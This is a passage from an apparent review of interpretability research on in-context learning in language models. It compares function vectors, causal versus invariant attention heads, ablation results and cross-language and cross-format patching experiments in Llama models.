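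This makes it unlikely that the invariant heads are unused, but two other factors could explain some of the damage. The random heads came from all layers, while the most invariant heads in Llama 3.1 70B were concentrated in layers 22 to 39 of 80, where removing any heads may do more harm. The most invariant heads may also include more causal heads than a random set would, as the top 100 did in the earlier study. Removing only invariant heads with low causal scores, and comparing the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers, would address both.

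In Llama 3.1 70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated symbols. This lowered the model's accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, even though the later invariant heads still contained enough information for a classifier to identify the pattern on every trial.

Opiełka and colleagues proposed two explanations for the original separation. The invariant heads might detect the relation and the causal heads apply it, or the invariant heads might be a backup that works independently. The removal results are compatible with both. If the invariant heads pass information to the causal heads, removing them should change the causal heads' outputs, but neither study measured those outputs.

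### Perpendicular vectors with a shared part

The claim that causal heads lack an invariant representation rests mainly on cosine similarity. Opiełka and colleagues argue that if function vectors contained a shared concept in linear form, cosine similarity should detect it. But two vectors can have low cosine similarity and still share a part that later layers use, as in the earlier example of paraphrases whose states differed only in style.

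Their results across formats suggest that something like this happens. Patching in outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to open-ended English questions by up to 0.23, although the function vectors for the two formats were nearly perpendicular.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) also found that cosine similarity poorly predicts what function vectors do. The study extracted vectors for 12 tasks in six models, using eight English templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors were 73.8% accurate with their own template and 74.4% with the others. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred. The study doesn't overturn the result about formats, because its vectors are differences between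 hidden states, not sums of attention-head outputs, and none of its templates is multiple choice. But it does weaken the inference that perpendicular vectors have different functions.

Causal heads can also be partly independent of language. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted translation vectors from English paired with one other language. In three models with about two to three billion parameters, these vectors improved the ranking of correct translations in ten languages. In each model, six to eight of the top ten causal heads were the same for every language pair.

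This seems to conflict with the French words in the "salty" example. But Opiełka and colleagues found that, in the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Both results make sense if the vectors carry a general signal to switch out of English and something else determines which language the model switches to.

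*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* most directly challenges the separation. It examined part of the hidden state instead of whole heads, and found that the same directions were both used by the model and stable across prompt formats. In layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, patching 73 of 4,096 directions recovered 78.8% of the accuracy lost when the examples were inconsistent, and patching all the others recovered none. Across three formats of the same prompt, the states had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 along those 73 directions, compared with 0.89 for the full state.

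However, the researchers chose the directions in one of the last layers that best predicted the correct answer's token. The patch could have supplied the answer rather than the relation, and the result would still look invariant if the question had the same answer in every format. All three formats were also open-ended. Repeating the experiment with multiple-choice questions would show whether the directions stay the same where the function vectors differed most.

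### From relations to sentence meanings

Both head-ranking studies concern rules that a model infers from examples. In these experiments, "antonym" is an instruction for what to do with the next word, and a model could represent such instructions differently from the meaning of a sentence. So the results don't show whether the components that detect a paraphrase are the ones the model uses to answer a question about it.

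Two studies come closer to testing meaning. Dumas and colleagues patched averaged concepts between languages, and Dasgupta and colleagues swapped invariant parts between sentences. Both interventions changed the output, but neither study ranked individual heads. Ranking them would require paraphrases and near misses such as "The cat chased the dog", along with a question whose answer depends on who chased whom.
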